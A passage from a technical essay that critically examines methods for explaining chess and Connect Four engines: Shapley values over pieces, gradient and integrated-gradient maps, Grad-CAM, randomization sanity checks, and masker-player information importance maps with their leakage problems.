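| Black rook, a7 | −0.27 | At most 0.001 higher |
| Black queen, b7 | −0.23 | At most 0.001 higher |

The last column follows from the rules and the scale. Removing either White piece lets Black win the other one and keep at least a rook. Removing either Black piece can hardly raise White's score, which is already almost 1. A deletion test would therefore confirm the importance of both White pieces and neither Black piece, even though the shares are correct by their own definition.

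### Running the calculation on Stockfish

The number of coalitions doubles with each extra piece. Fourteen pieces besides the kings form 16,384 coalitions, and the 30 in the starting position form over a billion. Spinnato gives Stockfish 17.1 up to 5 seconds for the original position and 0.1 seconds for each altered one, and evaluates at most 10,000 altered positions per board. The practical limit is around 14 pieces, which take about five minutes on a laptop.

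Above that limit, the program has to estimate the shares from a sample. Pálsson describes the usual procedure, which is to draw random orders, add the pieces one at a time in each order and average the changes in the evaluation. The fewer orders the program draws, the more likely it is to miss a combination that matters. Pálsson also used this procedure on the simpler game Breakthrough.

The different time limits can distort a share too. If Stockfish needs more than 0.1 seconds to find a tactic, it may find the tactic in the original position and miss it after the program deletes an unrelated pawn. The pawn would then get some of the credit for the tactic.

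Many coalitions are also unlike any position that occurs in a game. The version of Stockfish's network that Pálsson studied has eight sub-networks and uses one depending on the number of pieces on the board. Evaluating an endgame with 12 pieces, kings included, and all its coalitions would use three of them, so a piece's share can partly reflect differences between sub-networks. Searching ahead may reduce this effect. Training a network on boards with hidden pieces, as Hammersborg and Strümke do, would bring such coalitions closer to its training data.

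Some coalitions are illegal because deleting a piece has exposed the king of the side that isn't to move, so Spinnato's program gives the move to the other side. If the position is still invalid, for instance because both kings are in check, the program scores it 0.5. The paper presents this rule as a way to limit bias, but doesn't report how many coalitions needed it.

Switching the side to move affects one of the paper's examples. White has a king on c4, a queen on a8, a rook on f3 and a pawn on f4. Black has a king on f7, a queen on g1, a rook on d7 and pawns on e6, e7, g6 and g7. White is to move but scores only 0.031, and the f4 pawn has a share of −0.16, meaning that it hurts White. Spinnato's blog post of the same title explains that the pawn blocks White's rook, and that Black would be in checkmate if the pawn were gone.

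That mate exists only because the program switches the turn. With the pawn gone, the rook attacks Black's king while it is White's move. That position is illegal, so the program makes it Black's move, and Black is mated. White's score rises from 0.031 to about 1, a removal effect six times as large as the share.

The same switch happens in every coalition that contains the rook on f3 but not the pawn, so adding the pawn also gives the turn back to White. The rook is added before the pawn in half of all orders, so half of the comparisons behind the pawn's share change both the pawn and the side to move. Having the move usually helps, so the switch probably hides some of the harm the pawn does.

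The fallback score of 0.5 can credit a piece for a drop in score that the engine never calculated. Suppose White scores 0.95 in a position with ten pieces besides the kings, and would be winning just as easily without a certain pawn, but deleting that pawn leaves both kings in check. The program uses 0.5 for the new position and records a fall of 0.45. This comparison has a weight of 1/10, so it adds 0.045 to the pawn's Shapley value.

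Both kings stay on the board in every coalition, so they never get a share of the evaluation. In a position from a game between Khismatullin and Eljanov, White's best move is a quiet king move to g1, but the map has no score for the king. One way to score the king is to move it instead of deleting it, as *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* does.

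### What the example positions show

Spinnato's evidence is nine positions, most chosen to illustrate a theme. The paper contains no controlled test. It doesn't compare the maps with another method on a common set of positions, and it leaves a study with human learners to future work.

The trapped rook looks like one of the clearest examples. Each side has a rook and four pawns, but White scores 0.975. White's rook on b2 has a share of 0.56, while Black's rook on b5, hemmed in by pawns of both colours, has only 0.32 in Black's favour. The paper attributes the gap to the rooks' mobility. In two endgames with a bishop against a knight, the better piece also gets the larger share, which is the bishop in one and the knight, facing a bad bishop, in the other.

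In all three positions, however, the piece with the larger share belongs to the winning side. Shares have to add up to the evaluation, so the winning side's pieces must get more in total. We can divide a piece's share by its side's total to see whether the map singles out that piece.

| Position | White piece | Part of White's total | Black piece | Part of Black's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped rook | Rook, 0.56 | 52% | Rook, 0.32 | 54% |
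| Good bishop | Bishop, 0.36 | 36% | Knight, 0.26 | 38% |
| Good knight | Bishop, 0.27 | 37% | Knight, 0.40 | 36% |

The trapped rook accounts for slightly more of Black's total than the free rook does of White's. Black's pawns have lost at least as much of their value as the rook has, so the map doesn't single out the rook as the problem. Averaging over coalitions may be part of the reason, because the rook is trapped only in coalitions that keep the pawns around it, and the method assigns some of the loss to those pawns. But a crude rule that credited each side's pieces in proportion to their usual values, then scaled the totals to fit the evaluation, would produce much the same map. A better test would move the rook to a square where it isn't trapped and recompute the map.

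The pin is stronger evidence because the comparison is between pieces on the same side. Black's queen gets a smaller share than Black's rook, although a queen is normally worth nearly twice as much. Spinnato suggests that a novice could work out from the low score that White's bishop pins the queen. The map shows that something is wrong with the queen, but a queen about to be captured might also score low, so the reader still has to find the pin on the board.

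Another example uses a map of the evaluation to look for a move. White has a king on e8, a queen on e1, a rook on c7, a knight on a7 and a pawn on b7, against a king on b8 and a rook on a8. White can force mate in two, starting by moving the queen to b4. The knight's share is only 0.02, and the paper suggests that a solver could ignore it. But if Black's king captures the rook on c7, White mates by capturing on a8 with the pawn and promoting to a knight, which works only because the knight on a7 guards c6 and c8. The low share is reasonable as an account of why White is winning, since a queen and rook would win without the knight, but it is a poor guide to finding the mate in two.

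Finally, the paper proposes using Shapley values to compare engines. In a position from a game between Stockfish and AlphaZero, Stockfish gives White a score of 0.906, while Leela gives White 0.671.

| Piece | Share with Stockfish | Share with Leela |
|---|---|---|
| White rook, f6 | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| Black queen, h8 | −0.30 | −0.35 |

Spinnato concludes that Stockfish values the rook significantly more than the queen, while Leela treats them as similarly important. This matches the numbers, but the two engines' evaluations differ by 0.235, so their shares had to differ by that much in total. The rook and queen account for 0.11 of it. Part of the difference could come from the conversion, since Lichess built its curve for Stockfish's centipawns and a Leela centipawn may not mean the same thing. The position has 16 pieces besides the kings, more than the practical limit, so both columns are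 estimates from a sample. Differences of 0.05 or 0.06 in one position are weak evidence about what either engine values in general.

### Shapley values for chess concepts

Shapley values can also divide credit among concepts instead of pieces. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, did this for Stockfish 14.1, which still contained both the handwritten evaluation and the NNUE network. They recorded both evaluations, without any search, for 100,000 random positions from a Leela-generated dataset, then tried to predict each evaluation with a linear model of the 13 handwritten concepts.

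A coalition here is a set of concepts that the linear model may use. Its score is r², the proportion of the variation in the evaluations that the model reproduces. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to r² across coalitions. The average is useful because concepts overlap, so the amount one adds depends on which others are already in the model.

The first two columns of numbers below are the published values for the six largest concepts. "Winnable" adjusts the score in endgames that are hard to win, and "imbalance" rewards combinations such as a pair of bishops. The last two columns show each value divided by the total for all 13 concepts.

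| Concept | NNUE | Handwritten | NNUE, part of total | Handwritten, part of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 55% | 57% |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 25% | 15% |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7% | 5% |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 5% | 8% |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 3% | 4% |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 3% | 9% |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material, and more on dynamic concepts such as passed pawns, than the handwritten evaluation does. The difference in material nearly disappears in the last two columns. Most of that difference arises because the handwritten concepts reproduce the handwritten evaluation almost perfectly and the network's evaluation much less well. The differences in king safety and "winnable" remain.

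The network's figures are also inconsistent. Shapley values for r² should add up to the r² of the full model. The handwritten column adds up to 1.000, which matches the reported 0.999. The NNUE column adds up to 0.749, but the paper reports an r² of 0.497 and states that the concepts explain less than half of the variation. The two NNUE figures can't both describe the same linear model, so the exact sizes of the network's values are doubtful.

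These results are averages over many positions, so a concept with a low value can still decide a particular game. The low value for king safety also doesn't mean that the network ignores the king. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed about who was better, and found that the handwritten one often overestimated the danger from an immediate rook or queen attack. They think the network has found a better way of judging king safety that the handwritten concept doesn't capture. A Shapley calculation can only divide credit among the features on its list, so credit for whatever the network uses instead either goes to a related concept or is missing from r².

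## Reading importance from a network's gradients

SARFA and Shapley values both require running the engine again on altered positions, while a gradient method works on the original position. A neural network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple functions, so software can calculate how fast the output would change if one input changed slightly. This rate is called the gradient, and software computes it for every input at once by working backwards from the output, a method called backpropagation.

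Gradients are attractive mainly because they take little computation. One forward and one backward pass give a number for each of the 768 entries in the piece planes, whereas deleting 14 pieces one at a time takes 15 runs of the network, and computing their exact Shapley values takes 16,384. The gradient calculation also passes through every layer of the network, so nobody has to choose which board changes to try.

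### The four formulas

Let x be the network's input, xᵢ one of its entries, and F(x) the output to explain, such as a winning probability or the policy's score for a move. The plain gradient is:

∂F/∂xᵢ

A gradient has a natural meaning in a photograph, because a pixel can get slightly darker, but an entry in a chess plane is either 0 or 1. The gradient for White's rook on e1 is the rate at which the output would change if the rook's entry dropped slightly below 1. An empty square such as e4 also has gradients, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece that could stand there, and whoever draws the map has to turn those 12 numbers into one colour.

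Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by its entry:

xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

When the input planes contain only zeros and ones, multiplying each gradient by its input keeps the gradients for the pieces on the board and sets all the others to zero. In the back-rank position, seven numbers remain. Each one estimates the result of a deletion test, assuming the output keeps changing at the same rate until the piece is gone.

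Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which drop that assumption. The method starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Usually, 20 to 300 steps are enough. The usual baseline for images is a black picture, which is all zeros. On chess planes, all zeros means an empty board, without even the kings. Halfway along the line from this baseline to the back-rank position, the board holds half a rook on e1, half a king on g1 and half of each of the other five pieces.

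Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer instead of the input. In an AlphaZero-style network, this layer consists of many 8×8 grids called feature maps. Grad-CAM gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight, which is its average gradient over the 64 squares, and then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

wₖ = (1/64) Σᵢⱼ ∂F/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

This gives one score per square, but the score may not reflect the piece on that square. Each 3×3 convolution passes information one square further, so seven can carry it from one corner of the board to the other, and a network of 20 standard blocks has about 40 convolutions. A high score on a2 could therefore reflect information about g8. The averaging also loses detail, because a feature that helps on f7 and hurts equally on a2 gets a weight of zero.

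### When the gradient is nearly zero

Suppose a winning probability depends on a single piece through the curve f(x) = σ(10(x − 0.5)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probability is 0.993 with the piece on the board (x = 1) and 0.007 without it (x = 0), so removing the piece lowers the probability by 0.987. But the curve is almost flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.066. A gradient map would therefore show the piece at a fifteenth of its real effect, a problem called saturation.

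Integrated gradients recover the full 0.987 because adding up the slope between 0 and 1 gives the total change in the output. Approximating that sum with only four steps gives 0.992.

A gradient can also be too large. If the curve is σ(10(x − 1)) instead, the piece sits on its steepest part.

| Curve | Gradient at x = 1 | Integrated gradients | Cost of removing the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(10(x − 0.5)) | 0.066 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
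| σ(10(x − 1)) | 2.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The second gradient is 38 times the first, although removing the second piece has about half the effect.

Saturation is a particular concern in chess because winning probabilities flatten once one side is clearly ahead. One remedy is to explain the score before the final curve is applied. In the first example that score is 10(x − 0.5), so its gradient is 10 and removing x lowers the score by 10. This remedy doesn't help with flat regions deeper in the network. Stockfish's NNUE, as Pálsson describes it, contains clipped units, whose output stays constant outside a fixed range, so no gradient passes through them there.

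### What the axioms guarantee on a chessboard

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for integrated gradients from axioms, because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad map from a badly behaved network. Three of the axioms matter most here:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
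- Symmetry: two inputs get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline.

Many other paths lead from the baseline to the input, and each gives its own attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always preserves symmetry. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives further sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies.

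This is a problem for chess, where "every input" includes boards with fractions of pieces. Suppose White wins only if two attackers, a and b, are both present. One network calculates a·b and another calculates a·b². On any real board a and b are 0 or 1, so the networks always agree, and removing either attacker from a winning board lowers the output from 1 to 0. Starting from an empty board, integrated gradients give each attacker 1/2 for the first network, but give 1/3 to a and 2/3 to b for the second. This breaks no axiom, because the networks can differ on boards with fractional attackers, even though such boards never occur in a game.

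Shapley values give 1/2 each for both networks because the method adds only whole pieces. Sundararajan and colleagues object that some coalitions may be unlike anything in the training data, but in chess the straight line has the same problem, and arguably a worse version of it. In the saturation example, 86% of the attribution comes from values of x between 0.25 and 0.75. These values never occur in real positions, so a network trained on real positions may not give sensible outputs for them.

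The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline already contains attacker b, then a gets the full point and b gets nothing, for either network. An entry that is the same in the baseline and the position always scores zero, so a map can mark only entries that differ between the two.

| Baseline | What it stands for | What can get a score |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | A board without kings | Every piece, but no empty square |
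| Both kings on their current squares | A drawn position | Every piece except the kings |
| Average of many positions | A blur of fractional pieces | Pieces and empty squares |

With the first two baselines, a map of the back-rank mate can't show that the squares from e2 to e7 need to be empty. The all-zero baseline also affects inputs that aren't pieces. The network that Hammersborg and Strümke trained has a plane filled with ones in every position. Because that plane changes from zeros to ones, the map can attribute part of the evaluation to it, even though the plane carries no information about the game.

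### Gradient maps of chess networks

Hammersborg and Strümke applied Grad-CAM to AlphaZero-style networks from the Leela project. They found that the maps correctly marked important pieces and squares, but objected that the unmarked pieces surely mattered to the output too. They didn't test this by changing an unmarked piece, but Grad-CAM's formula supports the objection, because it sets negative totals to zero, so a piece that counts against the output can look the same as one that doesn't matter. Readers could also misread the maps, which show low values in red and high values in blue.

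Integrated gradients have been more useful for comparing kinds of input than for explaining single positions. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess*, Czech, Blüml and colleagues (2023) extended the input of an AlphaZero-style network from 39 planes to 52. The additions included a plane for each player showing all of that player's pieces, a plane for pieces giving check, and planes for the difference in material. They then averaged each plane's attribution to the value output. The planes showing all of a player's pieces scored as the most influential additions, while the move history and the kings' positions appeared to matter little. Spinnato distinguishes this kind of scoring, of input types across a dataset, from scoring individual pieces in one position.

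Czech and colleagues warn that the low score for the king may be misleading, since a king is always present and its position helps in some games and hurts in others. Positive and negative attributions then cancel in the average. Their baseline, the mean of all validation inputs, extends this problem to other inputs. If a network only counted material, for example, the queen planes would get positive attributions in some positions and negative ones in others, but these would average exactly zero over the positions that supplied the baseline, as would the attributions for every other plane. A low average is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores an input.

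There is better evidence that the new planes are useful as a group. Networks with the revised input were about 97 ± 30 Elo stronger than networks with the old input. This comparison measures how changing the input affects play, but it doesn't test the ranking of individual planes.

Software now makes such maps easy to produce. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) presents a library of more than 25 ready-made interpretability methods, including all four described above. Its chess example uses plain gradients on maia-1900, a small network in Leela's format that imitates human players, so the resulting maps are weak evidence about Leela's strongest networks.

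In the example position, Black mates in two with a rook that a bishop protects. The map for the best move gives positive scores to the rook and the bishop, which fits the mate. The map for Black's winning probability also gives a high positive score to White's queen, which Poupart explains by noting that a knight can capture it. Taken literally, a positive gradient predicts that removing White's queen would make Black less likely to win, which is hard to believe when Black already has a forced mate. A deletion test would check this prediction, but Poupart doesn't report one and describes the maps' predictive power as limited.

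### The random-weights check

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test of whether a map depends on the network's training. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps. If a map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Hammersborg and Strümke cite this paper as a reason to doubt Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM failed only when combined with guided backpropagation.

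The signs of the scores from input times gradient and integrated gradients were scrambled almost at once, but the maps still looked like the original picture. Adebayo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the multiplication by the input, whose shape dominates the map, especially when most of the input is zero.

Chess planes are an extreme case. With an empty-board baseline, a map of the back-rank position can mark only the seven pieces, whether the network is trained or random. If two maps rank those pieces in opposite orders, the rank correlation between them, ignoring signs and comparing all 768 entries, is still above 0.999 because they share 761 zeros. A fair check on chess networks would have to compare only the occupied entries. None of the three chess studies above reports such a check.

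Later work made the check look less decisive. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that when a picture contains a single object, a random network's map may correctly mark that object too. They built tasks without this problem. In one, each input combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's maps marked the relevant photograph, while an untrained network's maps marked both. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the check on these tasks, so it no longer separated the two methods.

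Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, found that the randomization check ranks methods differently from measures of how faithfully a map follows the network's output. They warn against using the check as the main reason to choose or discard a method. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two changes to the check, one to average out noise and one to avoid biased measures of similarity between maps.

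Failing a well-designed version of the check is still a good reason to distrust a map, but passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. This is a much weaker finding than agreement with game results or the rules of checkmate.

### Why gradients stop at the search

All these methods explain one pass through a network, but the engine chooses its move by search, and the search steps between the network's evaluations have no useful gradient.

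Leela plays the move with the most visits, and visits are whole numbers. A tiny change to the input either leaves every count the same or shifts a whole visit from one move to another, so the gradient of a visit count is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the count jumps. The search also needs a list of legal moves for each position, but the straight line used by integrated gradients includes boards with fractional pieces, for which the rules of chess don't define legal moves. Integrated gradients therefore can't be applied through the search.

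Freezing the search tree and calculating gradients only for the network evaluations in it would leave out much of what a piece does. In the back-rank position, removing the f7 pawn matters because it gives Black's king a legal move, and that move isn't in the frozen tree. The position after Re8 has no network evaluation because the search takes its value directly from the rules, so that value's gradient would be zero for all three pawns that make the mate possible.

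With alpha-beta search, the gradient covers even less. Stockfish's value for a position ordinarily comes from the evaluation at the end of a single line, so its gradient would reflect only the pieces in that final position, not the millions of other positions Stockfish searched to reject the alternatives.

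## Training a network to play with pieces hidden

Piece removal, Shapley values and gradients all explain a network that has already been trained, so someone still has to check that the network relied on the marked pieces. Hammersborg and Strümke try to make that check unnecessary by putting a second network in front of the chess network to select which pieces get through. The chess network can't use a piece that doesn't get through. They call the resulting map an information importance map, or II-map, and their abstract describes it as guaranteed to highlight "exhaustively and exclusively" the information the network uses.

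The guarantee covers only the playing network's input, and the network that hid the pieces was given the full position.

### How an information importance map works

The method uses two networks, a masker and a player. The masker receives the full position and outputs a probability Pᵢ for each of the 768 entries in the 12 piece planes. The program then draws a random number Xᵢ between 0 and 1 for every entry and compares the two:

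mᵢ = 1 if Pᵢ > Xᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The probabilities Pᵢ make up the map. An entry with a probability of 0.7 reaches the player in 70% of draws. In each draw, entries that don't get through are set to zero, so a hidden piece looks the same as an empty square. The planes that don't hold pieces, such as the one for the side to move, are never hidden.

The comparison's output jumps from 0 to 1, so it has no useful gradient, which is also true of the visit counts in Leela's search. Without one, backpropagation can't be used to work out which of the masker's probabilities to raise. Hammersborg and Strümke use a standard workaround called the straight-through estimator, which keeps the real zeros and ones in the forward pass but treats the jump as a smooth slope in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is inexact but usually good enough to learn from.

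Without a reason to hide anything, the masker could simply let the whole board through. The training loss therefore includes an L1 penalty, which here is the sum of the probabilities multiplied by a small constant λ:

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ Pᵢ

Showing a piece for certain adds a penalty of λ, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the prediction error by more than λ. If two White pieces guard the same escape square and either is enough, the masker can avoid a penalty of λ by showing only one. The map would then mark one guard and not the other, although they do the same job.

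Empty squares are also a problem because they are encoded as zeros, and hiding a zero leaves it a zero. The masker's probabilities for an empty square therefore don't change what the player receives. The published maps colour each empty square by the highest of its 12 probabilities, but that colour doesn't show whether the square needs to be empty. In the back-rank position, the map would again not explain the squares from e2 to e7.

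Training a strong player this way from scratch would take many games. Hammersborg and Strümke cite an estimate of about 12 million for a network that learns from played moves. They instead recorded the policy of a network that was already trained, and trained the masker and a new player together to reproduce it. The new player learns more from each position this way, because a policy gives a probability for every move, while a game record gives only the move played. They trained on 2,051,512 high-level games, going through the set once.

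In the preprint, Hammersborg and Strümke report that many combinations of masker and player were very unstable during training, which they attribute to the step that turns probabilities into zeros and ones. A smaller masker and a lower learning rate helped. The 2024 journal version in *Scientific Reports* omits this, but there they warn that a model retrained from scratch might not be identical. They expect it to be similar enough, though they don't compare maps from separate runs.

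### What the maps showed

Hammersborg and Strümke applied the trained pair to Lichess puzzles in which only one move gives a decisive advantage. They judged that most of the maps captured what a solver needs, but two of the exceptions are more informative than the successes.

One example is a mate in one. The map gives the mated king a low score, which could lead a reader to conclude that the king doesn't matter, although there is no mate without it. When the researchers moved the king to a less common square, its score rose sharply. They attribute this to how often the king and rook stand together in this way in high-level games. The player can assume where the king is, so the masker avoids the penalty for showing it. If so, the score measures how surprising the king's location is.

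In the other puzzle, a bishop makes the winning move, but the masker gave that bishop a very low score. The other pieces gave no clue that it was there, and the pair apparently missed the move. The guarantee implies this, because a player can't move a bishop it doesn't receive. The map explains a mistake that the masker probably caused, and the original network may well have found the move.

They also drew maps for positions from three famous games: the "Game of the Century", the first game of Garry Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, and the sixth game of the 2021 World Championship. The maps marked most of the immediate threats, including attacks on Black's knights in two of the positions, and gave low scores to pieces that seemed irrelevant. These are the researchers' own readings of selected positions. Apart from moving the mated king, they didn't delete or move pieces with low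 scores to see whether the policy changed. They say the method still needs tests with human participants and direct comparisons with other methods.

The maps alone also don't show why the player chose a particular move. The masker has to let through whatever the player needs for the whole policy, so a piece that matters only to the second-best move can score as highly as one that matters to the best move. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest, as future work, tying the map to a single move.

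### What the guarantee covers

Such a map describes the new player, not the Leela network whose policy the player copies. The two can reach the same move through different computations. The original network always received the whole board, and its training did not reward ignoring the mated king. A close match between their policies would at least show that the information the player received was enough to reproduce the original's output, but the article does not report how often they agree.

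For the new player, the guarantee still has a gap. Write m(s) for the mask that the masker chooses in position s. The player's output is

output = player(m(s) × s)

The position appears twice in this formula, so a hidden piece can still influence the output. Its own entry doesn't reach the player, but it can change which other pieces the masker shows.

Suppose that in the back-rank position the player only has to decide whether to play Re8. A masker that reveals the pieces relevant to this decision would show at least the rook on e1, Black's king and the three pawns, for a penalty of 5λ. The masker could instead compute whether Re8 is mate and show only the rook on e1 if it is, or only White's king if it isn't. The player would then learn to play Re8 whenever it receives the rook. Its decisions would be just as accurate, and the penalty would fall to λ.

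The map would then mark the rook and give the pawn on f7 a score of zero. Two deletion tests would disagree about that pawn:

| Test | What the player receives | Does it still choose Re8? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the f7 pawn and keep the old mask | The rook on e1 | Yes |
| Delete the f7 pawn and run the masker again | White's king | No |

The guarantee applies to the test in the top row. The test in the bottom row checks whether the move depends on the pawn, and by that test the pawn is essential.

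The mated king may be a real example of this. Suppose that, in positions with this arrangement of rook and pawns, Black's king is on its usual square 90% of the time. If the masker hid pieces at random, a player that received no king could be 90% sure of where it was. But if the masker hides the king only when it is on its usual square, the player can be certain, because Black always has a king and its absence from the input reveals its square. Hammersborg and Strümke's result fits this explanation, but it also fits their simpler one, that the player guesses the king's square from the other pieces. Hiding the king at random and measuring how much worse the player gets would help to distinguish the two.

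The article concedes that the method seems to make the model learn "somewhat adversarial representations", and that rewarding the masker for removing pieces may obscure information instead of removing it. It responds that any neural network probably has representations that look strange to people, and that the II-map at least makes them visible. That would be a good defence if the strange representations belonged to Leela. But the map may show something the method created, because the joint training and the penalty encourage the two new networks to develop a private code.

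### Explainers that hide the answer in the mask

Networks do develop such codes outside chess. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together, as the II-map does with its masker and player. One of these methods, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy when the predictor received only one pixel of each image. Since one pixel contains almost no information about which digit is shown, the selector had to recognise the digit itself and use the pixel's position to pass on its answer.

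Jethani and colleagues proved that the training rewards this. If the input determines the label exactly and there are at least as many input features as labels, the best solution under a penalty on shown features never shows more than one feature. They extended the idea to uncertain labels, where each pattern of shown features can stand for a different set of probabilities. The proof doesn't apply exactly to an II-map, because a chess masker can show only pieces that are on the board. But a position with 20 pieces has over a million subsets that the masker could show, which is still plenty for a code.

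*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (2024) describes two forms of the problem. In label leakage, the choice of mask carries information about the answer. In feature leakage, it carries information about the values of hidden features. The back-rank code above is an example of label leakage, while hiding the king only when it is on its usual square would be feature leakage.

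In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) analysed a case close to that of the king. They call an input a switch feature if the answer depends only on which of several ranges it falls in. In their proof, they construct a selector that hides the feature whenever it falls in one chosen range, and a predictor that treats a missing value as indicating that range. Accuracy stays the same and the penalty falls, so this pair scores better on the training objective than a pair that does not use hiding as a signal. If the chosen range is the most common one, the selector can leave an essential feature out of the explanation at least as often as that range occurs.

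Ellinson and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 11 inputs, where the sign of the last input, the switch feature, decided which formula produced the answer. The switch feature always mattered, and its sign was positive half the time, so the proof allows a selector to hide it in 50% of cases. Two selection methods, INVASE and L2X, marked it as important about 51% and 58% of the time. In another experiment, where the inputs were slightly correlated, INVASE marked it in only 5.9% of cases. This failure accounted for nearly all the important features INVASE missed. When the researchers corrected the switch feature by hand, the share of important features that INVASE found rose from between 83% and 90% to at least 99.8%.

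Ellinson and colleagues point out that their proof shows only that a leaking solution exists and scores better. Training may not reach it. So neither paper proves that the II-map leaks, but the map has the three features that produced the leaks elsewhere: joint training, a fixed value for hidden entries, and a reward for hiding.

There are two published remedies. Jethani and colleagues first train the predictor on inputs with randomly chosen features hidden, then train the selector. Random hiding encodes no message, so the predictor can't learn a code from it. Ellinson and colleagues keep the joint training but fill hidden entries with random values drawn from the data, so the predictor can't easily tell which entries are real. Both remedies recovered the switch feature, with a median success rate of 100%.

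Ellinson and colleagues draw a random value for each hidden feature independently of the others, which on chess input planes would often produce a board with two Black kings or none. Their stronger theoretical guarantee requires values that fit the visible features, so applying it to chess would mean generating plausible positions around the pieces shown. Training the player with features hidden at random seems easier to adapt to chess, and a study of Connect Four shows the drawbacks.

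### Hiding colours in Connect Four

Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play Connect Four with the colours of some discs hidden. Two players drop coloured discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. The input has one plane for each player's discs and one for the empty squares. To hide a disc, the program sets its entry in the colour planes to zero and leaves the empty-square plane unchanged. The input then shows that the square is occupied, but not by which colour. This avoids the II-map's ambiguity, in which a hidden piece looks like an empty square.

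They trained three agents by self-play:

- FI always received full information.
- PI-50 had a random share of the colours hidden each turn, from none to half.
- PI-100 had a random share hidden each turn, from none to all.

The agents then played against a tree-search opponent, with 1,000 games at each of three strengths. The table shows their win rates.

| Opponent's simulations | FI | PI-50 | PI-100 |
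|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.972 | 0.793 | 0.684 |
| 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.660 | 0.469 |
| 2,000 | 0.910 | 0.497 | 0.328 |

Training with hidden colours made the agents much weaker, even when they could see the whole board. The loss was less clear in one game between two perfect solvers, where PI-50 predicted 39 of the 41 moves, as many as FI, and PI-100 predicted 29. But one game is weak evidence compared with thousands. A chess network trained this way would probably also play worse than the original, so any explanation of its moves would describe a weaker player.

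In return, hidden colours become a familiar input. When Wäldchen and colleagues hid more colours at random during play, FI's results fell towards those of a random player, while PI-50 still did better than a random player even with every colour hidden. Training hid colours at random, so PI-50 could not learn to infer anything from which ones were hidden.

### Shapley values on familiar inputs

These agents make it possible to compute Shapley values without creating strange board positions. A coalition is a set of discs whose colours remain visible, and its score is the probability that the network gives to the move it would choose with full information. Every disc stays in place, whereas Spinnato forms chess coalitions by removing pieces from the board.

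Wäldchen and colleagues estimated the values from about 26,500 random orders, enough to give each estimate a 99% chance of being within 0.01 of the true value. PI-50 had never trained with more than half of the colours hidden, so for that agent they used only coalitions with at least half of them visible. These partial Shapley values rely only on the kind of input the agent saw in training, but they no longer have to add up to the total change in the output.

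To check the results on positions with a known answer, the researchers let the agent play against itself and collected 500 boards where it was at least 90% sure of a winning move. The move wins because three discs are already in place to make a line of four with it, much as the three pawns help make Re8 mate. A good map should rank those three discs highest.

The partial Shapley values found at least two of the three on at least 75% of boards. On a board with 20 discs, three discs picked at random would include at least two of them about 5% of the time. Full Shapley values, which include coalitions with almost nothing visible, did worse, even for PI-100, which had trained on such inputs. When more than half the colours were hidden, PI-100's policy became essentially random on many boards.

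Wäldchen and colleagues suspect the training objective is the cause. When few colours are visible, there is often no sensible best move to learn, and nothing else in training strongly pushed the policy towards equal probabilities. They suggest training a network to predict values instead, since "about a 50% chance of winning" is a reasonable answer even for a player that knows very little. Familiar inputs are therefore necessary for trustworthy Shapley values, but not sufficient.

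### A tournament between maps

If a map marks the information that a player needs, a player restricted to that information should still play well. Wäldchen and colleagues tested this with a tournament in which both players were the same agent, PI-50, but used different saliency methods. Before each move, PI-50 received the full board, and the saliency method scored the colours by their importance to the move it would choose. The program kept the highest-scoring half of the colours, hid the rest, and let PI-50 choose again. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, and a draw counted as half a win.

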